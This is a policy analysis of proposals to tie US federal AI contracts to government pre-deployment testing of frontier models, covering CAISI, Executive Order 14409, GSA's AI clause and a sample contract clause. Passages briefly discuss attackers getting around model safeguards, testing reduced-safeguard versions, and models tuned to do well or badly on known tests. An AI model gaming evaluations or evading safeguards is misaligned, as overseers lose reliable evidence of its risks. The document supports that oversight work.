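# Making US Government Pre-Deployment Testing a Condition of Federal Contracts for Frontier AI Developers

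## The government's AI testers and how agencies buy AI

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an AI model by an outside body before the developer releases it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, is the civilian body that does most of this work in the US government. It examines whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, take part voluntarily. No federal law requires them to submit a model, and CAISI cannot block a release.

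The federal government both tests frontier models and uses chatbots and other tools built on them. The public now uses some of these tools directly. America.gov, a portal for federal services that President Trump unveiled in September 2026, runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Some proposals would require developers who want federal customers to let the government test their models first. Judging these proposals requires knowing where the testers came from and how federal purchasing works.

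### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration founded the unit in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST calibrates instruments, sells reference materials, accredits laboratories and publishes technical guidance that is mostly voluntary for companies. It does not license products. The new institute likewise started with technical staff and good relations with industry but no power to compel anyone.

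It therefore relied on agreements with AI companies. According to ABC News in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), leading companies promised the Biden administration that they would share details of their models with the new unit and follow the government's guidelines on tests and transparency reports. The first formal testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, came in August 2024. The institute later ran a pre-deployment test jointly with its British counterpart.

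In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new mission. He presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, judged that the center's core function of evaluating frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons had stayed largely the same. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, welcomed the survival of the "core mission under a new name" in a statement carried in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

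CAISI's duties have changed little, except in wording, since the Commerce Department announced them in June 2025 in a statement that SSTI reproduced. In late November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still described the unit as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems. Its staff write security guidelines and help companies draw up voluntary standards. They sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They also assess foreign systems, checking those of adversaries for backdoors and covert influence, and coordinate evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. CAISI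 also represents the United States abroad against foreign rules that it considers burdensome to American technology.

The word "voluntary" in this mission matters most for contracts. If agencies refused to buy from developers who had not gone through CAISI, the center would change from a point of contact into a checkpoint. The 2025 mission does not prepare it for that job, but does not forbid it either.

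The White House expanded CAISI's role in July 2025 with the AI Action Plan, the administration's main statement of AI policy. The plan put the center in charge of national-security assessments of models and made it part of a wider "AI evaluations ecosystem". The White House also used the plan to direct regulators to explore using evaluations when applying existing law to AI, as Tom's Hardware noted. That would give test results some legal weight in regulation, but not in agencies' decisions about which AI to buy.

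By May 2026 CAISI had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners and completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A month later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up another voluntary process for the government to examine models before release.

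All this rests on executive decisions. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that lawmakers had drafted bills to give CAISI permanent legal standing and that none had passed. One commerce secretary rewrote CAISI's mission by announcement, and another could do the same. A procurement rule that named CAISI as the tester would depend on a body that Congress has not established.

### The renaming of 2026 and the Super Intelligence Force

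On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the order's full text. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on October 12. The text below uses "CAISI" for the unit under any of its three names and keeps the term "AI".

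NIST also runs a separate consortium of outside organizations that works on measurement and evaluation methods. Its former name, the AI Safety Consortium, is easily confused with the institute's. Like the institute, it has dropped the word "safety" and is now called the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (The National, 2026).

The renaming matters slightly for anyone drafting a contract rule. New agency documents use "SI", but statutes still use "artificial intelligence", and agencies need not revise contracts they have already signed. Both terms cover the same systems for now, because the order defines SI by the existing statutory definition of AI. MeriTalk reported that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new legal definition and say whether it should replace the old one. If it did, the scope of any contract condition that relied on the statutory definition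 would change too.

Five days after the order, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts the group's 120-day term from that date, so the term ends on February 12, 2027, unless the administration extends the work or moves it elsewhere. The charter allows either, according to TechRadar's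 *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The Force must report to Trump within that term on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Under its charter, it must also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. These details come from press accounts, including Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*; the White House had released little about the group when that article appeared. Michael is to build a system for reporting such incidents. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the White House accord of September 29, in which six companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight.

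The accord is voluntary, and Stan, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Force's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that when officials met the signatories on December 3, they set dates for the companies' own measures, including an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and a board committee meeting by the end of January 2027. A testing condition could still come out of the Force's report, where it would fit best under standards for advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has objected that the initiative lacks a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and the same objection applies to CAISI.

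### How an agency buys AI

In March 2026, CAISI partnered with the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for the government, to establish ways to evaluate AI systems, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Whether evaluations could determine which companies sell to the government depends on how agencies make purchases.

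Suppose a department wants software that summarizes benefit claims. A contracting officer, the official with authority to sign for the government, publishes a **solicitation** describing what the department needs, how it will compare offers and what terms the winner must accept. Companies submit offers, the department scores them against the published criteria, and the contracting officer makes an **award**. A company that thinks the department broke its own rules can protest, either to the Government Accountability Office, which is Congress's auditor, or in court. Agencies therefore have reason to put every requirement in the solicitation, since one that appears later gives the losing bidder a ground for protest.

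To win a contract, a company needs **eligibility** as well as a good offer. Before the award, the contracting officer has to find that the company has the money, the record and the integrity to do the work, and that no law bars it from the contract. Agencies can suspend or debar a company for misconduct, which generally shuts it out of new contracts across the government. For some goods the government adds a qualification requirement, which is a test or other demonstration of quality that the seller must complete before the award. Military buyers use such requirements for parts whose failure would be dangerous.

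Excluding a developer from federal sales can hurt it and lead to litigation. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still open in May, Tom's Hardware reported. That dispute was about the military's terms of use for a model, not test results, but a developer excluded under a testing condition may well sue too, and the government would then have to show its legal basis.

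After the award, contract clauses bind the seller for the life of the contract, and a seller that breaks them can lose the contract or part of its payment. A seller that knowingly makes a false claim to the government can also face heavy damages under the False Claims Act. The difference between an eligibility check before award and a contract clause matters more for AI than for most goods, because developers replace their models every few months. The check covers only the model on offer at the time, so the agency needs a clause that requires the seller to submit each new version for testing.

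Most of these steps follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for purchases by executive agencies. It prescribes procedures and standard clauses, and departments add their own supplements. A testing condition in the FAR would reach nearly every agency at once. Amending the FAR normally takes a proposed rule, public comment and a final rule, although an agency head can authorize departures from it for a class of the agency's own contracts. Some deals fall outside the FAR. The Defense Department, for example, often pays for prototypes through "other transactions", flexible agreements that Congress created to attract companies without experience of government contracting.

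Many agencies buy AI tools without writing a full solicitation. GSA negotiates **government-wide contracts** in advance. The largest is its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of vendors with agreed terms and prices. Agencies place orders from the catalog, usually after a short competition among its vendors, and the terms GSA writes into the schedule apply to those orders. GSA could impose a testing condition on a large share of federal AI purchases this way, without waiting for a change to the FAR.

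Agencies also buy models **through a cloud company or reseller**. A department that already rents computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google can use frontier models through the same account, and often a reseller holds the contract and passes the order along. The developer may therefore have no contract with the government. In that case, a clause can bind the developer only if the reseller must repeat it in its own contract with the developer. Procurement lawyers call this flowing the clause down, and the rules restrict which clauses flow down to suppliers of commercial products. Alternatively, the government could require resellers to offer only models it has tested. Cloud services already face a similar requirement under FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes them for agency use after a standard security assessment. An agency can also get a model inside office software it bought for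 another purpose, and the contracting officer may not know which developer made the model.

### The proposal

The general proposal is a testing condition, which would make a developer of frontier models eligible for federal contracts only if it lets government testers examine its models before release. An access-only condition requires the developer to submit the model, whatever the testers find, while a pass-fail condition also requires the government to judge the result acceptable. A testing condition is weaker than a licensing law, which would bind every developer, because a company that wants no federal business could refuse testing and still sell to everyone else.

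The drafters of a testing condition must decide which developers and contracts it covers and whether it applies to sales through resellers. They need authority for it, either in existing procurement law or in a new statute. They must also decide whether to test only for dangerous capabilities or also for how well the model does the job the agency is buying it for, and whether testers get a version with the safeguards removed. The consequence of a bad result could range from a private report to the developer to the loss of a contract. Drafters also have to consider secrecy, because test data could help a competitor or an attacker, and members of the public can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. CAISI's testing capacity may be the tightest limit. ABC News put its allocation at $10 million a year, and every developer that wanted to sell to the government would have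 to wait for its tests.

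## The voluntary agreements and the 2026 executive order

Developers can let the government test their models under two voluntary programs: CAISI's testing agreements and, since the summer of 2026, a separate test of hacking ability that the security agencies run under Executive Order 14409. A contract rule could build on either program, but it would have to turn choices developers now make into requirements.

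### The testing agreements

The main clause of the August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute access to "major new models from each company prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the agreements also provided for joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks. In its announcement, the institute called each agreement a memorandum of understanding, which records what two parties intend to do and does not normally create duties that a court would enforce.

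CAISI later renegotiated both agreements. On May 5, 2026, when NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said the renegotiated terms reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, but it did not say which clauses had changed. NIST called the 2026 documents "agreements" and released no text, so their exact legal form is not public. The known terms come from NIST's description and the companies' statements.

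CAISI can test a model both before and after release. Testing after release is useful because developers keep adjusting a model and its safeguards once people are using it. NIST says developers also "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards. If an ordinary chatbot refuses a tester's request to write code that breaks into a server, the tester learns that the refusal worked on that request, but not whether the model could have written the code. Testers can find out by using a version without refusals. The model's underlying ability matters because attackers often find ways around safeguards.

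The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers can use questions that would themselves reveal secrets. Evaluators from other agencies may take part. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. This lets CAISI draw on people who know far more than its own staff about weapons or network attacks.

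In Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said work under the company's agreement would include testing its frontier models, assessing their safeguards and helping to reduce risks to national security and public safety. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute. NIST said the tests also help officials understand how American AI compares with that of other countries.

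CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of advanced models that developers had not yet released. The total also includes assessments made after release, and NIST did not break it down by company. It shows that CAISI has experience, but not that every important model is tested before launch.

The terms that NIST has made public leave out most of what a contract rule would need. They do not include a duty to:

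- **Submit every model.** The 2024 clause applied to "major" new models. NIST has not said who decides which models are major, or whether the word survived the renegotiation.
- **Allow a minimum time for testing.** A developer could hand over a model a few days before launch.
- **Fix what the testers find.** NIST described any product improvements that follow as voluntary.
- **Publish a result.** The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI has since stopped publishing its own research, and Congress began asking why in August 2026, ABC News reported.
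- **Stay in the program.** NIST has not mentioned any penalty for a company that leaves.

The unpublished texts may contain some of these duties, although that would fit poorly with CAISI's mission of voluntary cooperation. Participation also has gaps, since Meta was not among the five labs Tom's Hardware listed in May, although the article said every major US frontier lab now took part. A testing condition could add the missing duty to submit models, and a pass-fail version could also push developers to fix the problems testers find.

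### The cyber testing program under Executive Order 14409

According to Tom's Hardware, news outlets reported on May 4, the day before NIST's announcement, that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model. Trump then called off a first signing of an executive order, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The order he signed on June 2 set up a voluntary review.

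Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, required the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA) to build the program within 60 days, in consultation with several other officials, including the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI. It therefore created a second testing program beside CAISI's, with different people in charge, and did not explain how the two fit together.

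The agencies must develop a classified process for testing how good models are at advanced cyber operations, then set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold is based only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify, though CAISI's agreements cover that kind of risk.

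Keeping such tests secret stops developers from training a model to do well or badly on the specific tasks, and stops foreign governments from learning which attacks worry the NSA. But the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. Outsiders also cannot comment on the criteria, as they usually can when a federal body sets standards. The order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", at the agencies' discretion.

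**The designation.** The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The order does not make clear whether the "determination" is the choice of the threshold, the decision on a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both and objects that one official would write and apply the standard, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

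The federation proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, with cleared federal agencies still making the final decision. These centers work under contract to the government and do not depend on money from AI developers. The federation concedes that the extra step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centers already have secure facilities and technical staff. A mistake does a developer little harm while designation leads only to an invitation. If a federal contract depended on the designation, a mistake would matter much more, and the case for an outside check would be stronger.

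**Access for up to 30 days.** Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers three days is still within the order's terms. The period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on October 1 and to everyone on November 1, the government's access would start on September 1 at the earliest and end on October 1. Press accounts often omit both details and describe the period as 30 days before release.

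The access is subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider risk. The order leaves the details open, and Ropes & Gray advised developers to study them carefully before opting in. The Congressional Research Service raised concerns that participating companies may face probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and that a federal store of sensitive model details could become a target for attackers.

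The government and the developer then choose together which trusted partners get early access, to give defenders a head start. A power company, for example, could use a strong model to find and repair flaws in its own software before criminals have an equally capable tool. The order also directs CISA to help agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

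The order has no criteria for choosing these partners. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish some, and Ropes & Gray warned of a tiered market in which certain companies get the best models first. Under this plan, agencies could be using the same models that the NSA had just tested, but the order does not make the test a condition of purchase.

Section 3 attaches no consequence to a test result and disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement. The Congressional Research Service identified three ways the program could miss dangerous models: a major developer could decline to take part, the agencies could draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the problem. The agencies must also fund the new work from existing appropriations.

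### The unpublished framework

Days before the August 1 deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the framework was really voluntary. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration did not release it.

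Part of the secrecy follows from the order, which made the benchmarking classified. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. People familiar with the matter told Politico that the vetting would apply only to US developers' top products and would exempt cheaper AI software, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

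CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished and that the White House had given no date for releasing it. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results of a review, or even whether a company took part. OpenAI's submission of its Astra model is public knowledge only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed it. He called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House to release the framework. Tim Harper of the center argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues.

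Semafor's columnist was less concerned. He agreed that secret tests for drugs or cars would not inspire confidence, but thought it too early to expect anyone to certify a model as safe. He saw the program's real value as giving the government an early look at coming capabilities, including offensive cyber capabilities that it would want to keep private anyway.

That is a reasonable defense of secret test questions but a weaker one of secret procedures, because an attacker gains little from knowing how long a review lasts or which companies it applies to. An agency that wanted to use the order's program as a contract condition would first have to publish the procedures, even if the tasks and the threshold stayed classified. Otherwise, bidders could not comply with requirements they had not seen, and a small developer competing against OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could fairly complain that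 its rivals had read a draft.

### How voluntary the testing is

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (republished in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

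The companies' compliance is harder to judge. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to the British institute, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. But Anthropic told the institute that no organization outside the United States had access, so the company may have restricted the launch for its own reasons. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* recounts that Anthropic said in its announcement of the model that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, which suggests the government had some say over who got the model. The British institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the US review, but neither side has said which government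 saw it first.

The companies were formally free to refuse, but in practice they had to choose, as Politico put it, between withholding models from a valued testing partner and displeasing the White House. Anthropic had particular reason to be careful because it was in a dispute with the Pentagon and had received a government directive in June to suspend access to its Fable 5 model. A company that depends on the administration's goodwill in several other matters may see little difference between a request and an order.

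The administration then reversed this policy. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report of October 11 that developers could again share models with the British institute before release. The original policy had become public only 17 days earlier.

Ropes & Gray predicted in June that developers could come to feel bound by the program, mainly because voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the expected standard. In September the pressure came from the White House instead. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) went further than Ropes & Gray and said that a Senate bill to license advanced models would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The British episode does not support quite so strong a claim, because officials asked to test first and nobody reported that they claimed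 a right to approve the release. Still, they asked for more than the order provides, since section 3 does not address testing by foreign governments.

This strengthens the case for a written condition. A company can read a contract clause, plan for it and challenge it in court, while an informal request can appear and disappear within weeks. But officials could still make informal requests, and the clause would give them something more to withhold from a company that refused.

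The distinction between voluntary and mandatory measures has become unclear in other areas too. On October 9, the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. But in the charter it adopted six days later, the group still treated a legal duty to report as a question for study.

Under the voluntary White House accord of September 29, the six companies are to set up internal teams to monitor their models' capabilities and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa* reported that by November the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies kept their promises.

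## Proposals to tie federal contracts to testing

On May 11, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) sent Trump a letter asking the government to withhold federal contracts from developers whose models had not passed a government test. This was a stronger measure than the executive order on cyber testing that he signed three weeks later. The letter appears to be the most explicit public proposal for a testing condition, and few others seem to exist.

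### What ARI asked for

The proposal in the letter, which was signed by ARI's president, Brad Carson, would cover developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train frontier models in the previous 12 months. It would also cover frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI products and services. Affiliates' spending and revenue would count toward these thresholds, so a company could not avoid the rule by splitting its training and sales among subsidiaries. CNA noted that California's safety reporting law uses a similar threshold.

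ARI chose to name developers rather than models because a system's abilities now depend on the model, how much computing power the system uses, and its scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets it use tools or work through a long task. Drawing on a 2025 Carnegie Endowment essay by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, ARI argued that a threshold based only on a model's characteristics could soon be out of date. A spending threshold also spares small companies.

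A contracting officer would find a list of companies easier to apply than a technical test. But a company threshold does not determine which models a company must submit. Large developers also release small models for narrow tasks such as transcribing speech, and the letter does not specify whether those need testing.

For enforcement, ARI listed three steps that the administration could take without waiting for Congress:

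- NIST and CAISI would develop evaluation methods, benchmarks and formats for disclosure.
- Agencies would make federal contracts depend on a completed evaluation and on "receiving a greenlight for release".
- Developers would have to report on cyber risks and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government collect information from industry.

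Requiring a green light makes this a pass-fail condition. The letter does not say who would give the green light. ARI wanted CAISI to have a technical advisory role "at a minimum" and mentioned a working group and the national laboratories as other possible participants.

The letter also does not specify which contracts the condition would cover. Google sells the government cloud computing and office software as well as AI models. If the condition covered only AI contracts, a failed test would cost Google its federal sales of Gemini. If it covered all federal contracts, Google could also lose business unrelated to AI.

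ARI proposed that reviewers recuse themselves if their agency was in a lawsuit, contract dispute or enforcement action with the developer. That rule would have kept Pentagon reviewers from testing Anthropic's models this year. The letter also asked for audits by the Government Accountability Office and a public catalog of test methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details. These protections would matter more under a testing condition than they do now, because a company could lose its federal customers over a biased review.

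### Other uses of contracts as leverage

Most other calls for mandatory testing seek legal power over the release itself. More than 60 Trump allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter that the conservative group Humans First organized in May. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quoted the letter's demand for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous systems. The signers compared frontier models to nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government controls or certifies regardless of who buys them. The quoted passages do not mention contracts.

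Anthropic and OpenAI have also published plans. Anthropic's would model testing on the Federal Aviation Administration and let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator could not block a deployment. The institute cautioned that most of what OpenAI's plan needs to work does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

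The Federation of American Scientists' proposal is closer to procurement because it models its plan for outside assessors on FedRAMP. But the plan concerns the NSA's designation of covered frontier models, which does not affect whether an agency can buy a model.

The administration has used contracts to pressure developers over matters other than testing. In May, when testing was still voluntary, Whitford's *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (2026) described federal contracts as a "mechanism of influence". The clearest case is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over a demand that the military be free to use its model for "all lawful purposes", as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) recounted. Tom's Hardware reported that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a six-month phaseout of the company's tools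 across the government. Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI did not protect its sales. By August, tech companies were pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing", according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026).

### The testing right that GSA already has

GSA's standard AI clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, lets the government test the AI it buys, but GSA does not require developers to submit models before release. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause reserves the government's right to run "automated assessments" of a large language model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors the government chooses. The government may suspend use of the model at any time.

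The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data enters or leaves the model. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reported that it applies to new GSA solicitations and the resulting contracts, and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule in a November 6 update, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA issued the clause as a departure from its own regulations and must still put it through formal rulemaking with public comment.

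GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in March, shows how such assessments might work. The government would use its own benchmarks to test the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and the contractor would have to supply an interface through which the government could run them automatically. The government could share the results with the contractor but would not have to reveal the questions or methods.

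The clause lets an agency inspect what it buys. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, for example, can check whether the answers are accurate and whether the chatbot refuses harmful requests. The agency cannot use the clause to demand an unreleased model, and by the time it runs a test, banks, hospitals and criminals may already have access to the same model. Automated benchmarks also don't include the kind of testing in which a weapons specialist spends days probing a model by hand. The right to test for "other factors" is broad, and GSA could ask CAISI for help under their March partnership, but they would still be testing a model the government had already bought.

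The clause may also not bind the developer. A contractor has to pass its terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data. If a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own servers, the developer may never handle that data. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that the contractor remains responsible even when it does not control the underlying model.

The clause's notice period may be its most useful part for a testing condition. A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change such as adding or replacing a model. If a change weakens a model's safeguards, the contractor has seven days to report it. An agency could use the 30 days to ask whether CAISI had tested the new model, though the clause does not require it to.

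The March draft also barred the AI system from refusing government requests on the basis of the company's "discretionary policies". A developer's policy of refusing to help with cyberattacks could fall under that term, so a contracting officer could treat a refusal as a breach even though a CAISI tester would treat it as a working safeguard. An agency that imposed both this term and a testing requirement would need to say which one prevails.

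### The five parts of a testing condition

The table divides a testing condition into five parts. ARI's letter and GSA's clause each leave some of them open.

| Part | ARI's letter | GSA's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Frontier developers above a spending or revenue threshold | Contractors that supply a language model, and subcontractors that handle government data |
| What triggers the duty | The planned release of a model | The government's decision to run an assessment |
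| What the developer or contractor must supply | Left for NIST and CAISI to decide | The model under contract |
| What proves compliance | A completed evaluation and a green light | Documents and subcontractors' attestations, with no test certificate |
| What failure costs | Federal contracts | Suspension of the model, and possibly termination of the contract |

The clause below is the author's illustration, and no agency or lawmaker has proposed it. It uses ARI's thresholds but requires a developer only to give testers access, so the developer can comply whatever the testers find.

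A federal contract clause could require any contractor that supplies a covered developer's model, directly or inside another product, to obtain the developer's written agreement to testing before release. The clause would cover frontier model developers that, counting affiliates, spent at least $100 million on training compute in the past 12 months or earned at least $500 million from AI in the past year. At least 30 days before giving any outside customer access to a new frontier model, or to an update that materially increases a model's capabilities, the developer would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the model, a reduced-safeguard version and the results of its own safety tests. This would apply whether or not the government planned to buy the model. Within those 30 days, CAISI would issue a certificate naming the model version and confirming that the developer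 had met these requirements. If CAISI missed the deadline, a receipt for the submission would serve as the certificate. If the developer gave an outside customer access without a certificate or receipt, the government would place no new orders for any of the developer's models until CAISI had finished testing, and it could also suspend use under existing orders.

Suppose a developer called Tamarack spent $300 million on training last year. The Department of Labor uses Tamarack's current model through a cloud company, which holds the contract and has obtained Tamarack's written agreement. Tamarack plans to give its next model to a few banks on February 15, 2027, and to the public on March 1. The banks are outside customers, so Tamarack must submit the model to CAISI by January 16.

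In the first week of February, CAISI finds that the reduced-safeguard version can break into test networks that Tamarack's previous model could not, and it tells the company. Under the sample clause, CAISI still issues the certificate, and Tamarack decides whether to strengthen its safeguards, delay the launch or go ahead. The clause gives the government about ten days' warning and the developer a chance to fix the problem.

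ARI's version would change paragraph (d) so that CAISI or another official would issue the certificate only after judging the model fit for release. Tamarack would then have to satisfy the reviewers, or release the model anyway and give up its federal sales.

If Tamarack went ahead without a certificate, paragraph (e) would also hurt the Department of Labor. The department could not order more of the older model, even though that model had caused no trouble, and might have to stop using it. A milder clause would bar only the untested model. But a developer could then keep selling its older models to the government while releasing new ones untested, so it would have less reason to comply.

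If the cloud company wants to move the department to the new model on March 1, GSA's clause would require written notice by January 30, in the middle of the test. The department would know a new model was coming but not what CAISI had found, because the certificate in paragraph (d) contains no findings. Drafters could let CAISI share its results with the buying agency, though every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

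In April, Tamarack prepares an update that lets the model work unattended for longer. If the update materially increases the model's capabilities, Tamarack must give CAISI another 30 days. Tamarack is the first to decide whether it does, and has a commercial reason to call the update minor. CAISI could publish examples of material changes, or the clause could set a measurable trigger, such as a given rise in the score on a named benchmark. A measurable trigger would give developers a reason to keep scores just below it.

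Paragraph (d) protects Tamarack from a backlog at CAISI, but in a busy month a model could be released with a receipt and no completed test.

### Support and opposition

ARI is the clearest supporter of tying federal contracts to testing. The Humans First signers support mandatory review, and Anthropic wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous release, so both might accept a contract condition as a partial step, but neither appears to have endorsed one.

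No prominent critic seems to have specifically criticized tying contracts to testing, perhaps because ARI's proposal was a single item in a letter about other things. The closest objection is to mandatory review in general. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, Carvao accepted that the American plan differs from China's system, which ties review to censorship and state supervision, but warned that a safety review can gradually become licensing. He wanted testing to be transparent and limited to clearly defined high-risk capabilities. His objection applies more to a pass-fail condition than to the sample clause, which gives CAISI no say over the release. But even a rule that requires only access could move toward licensing if officials began adding demands to the certificate.

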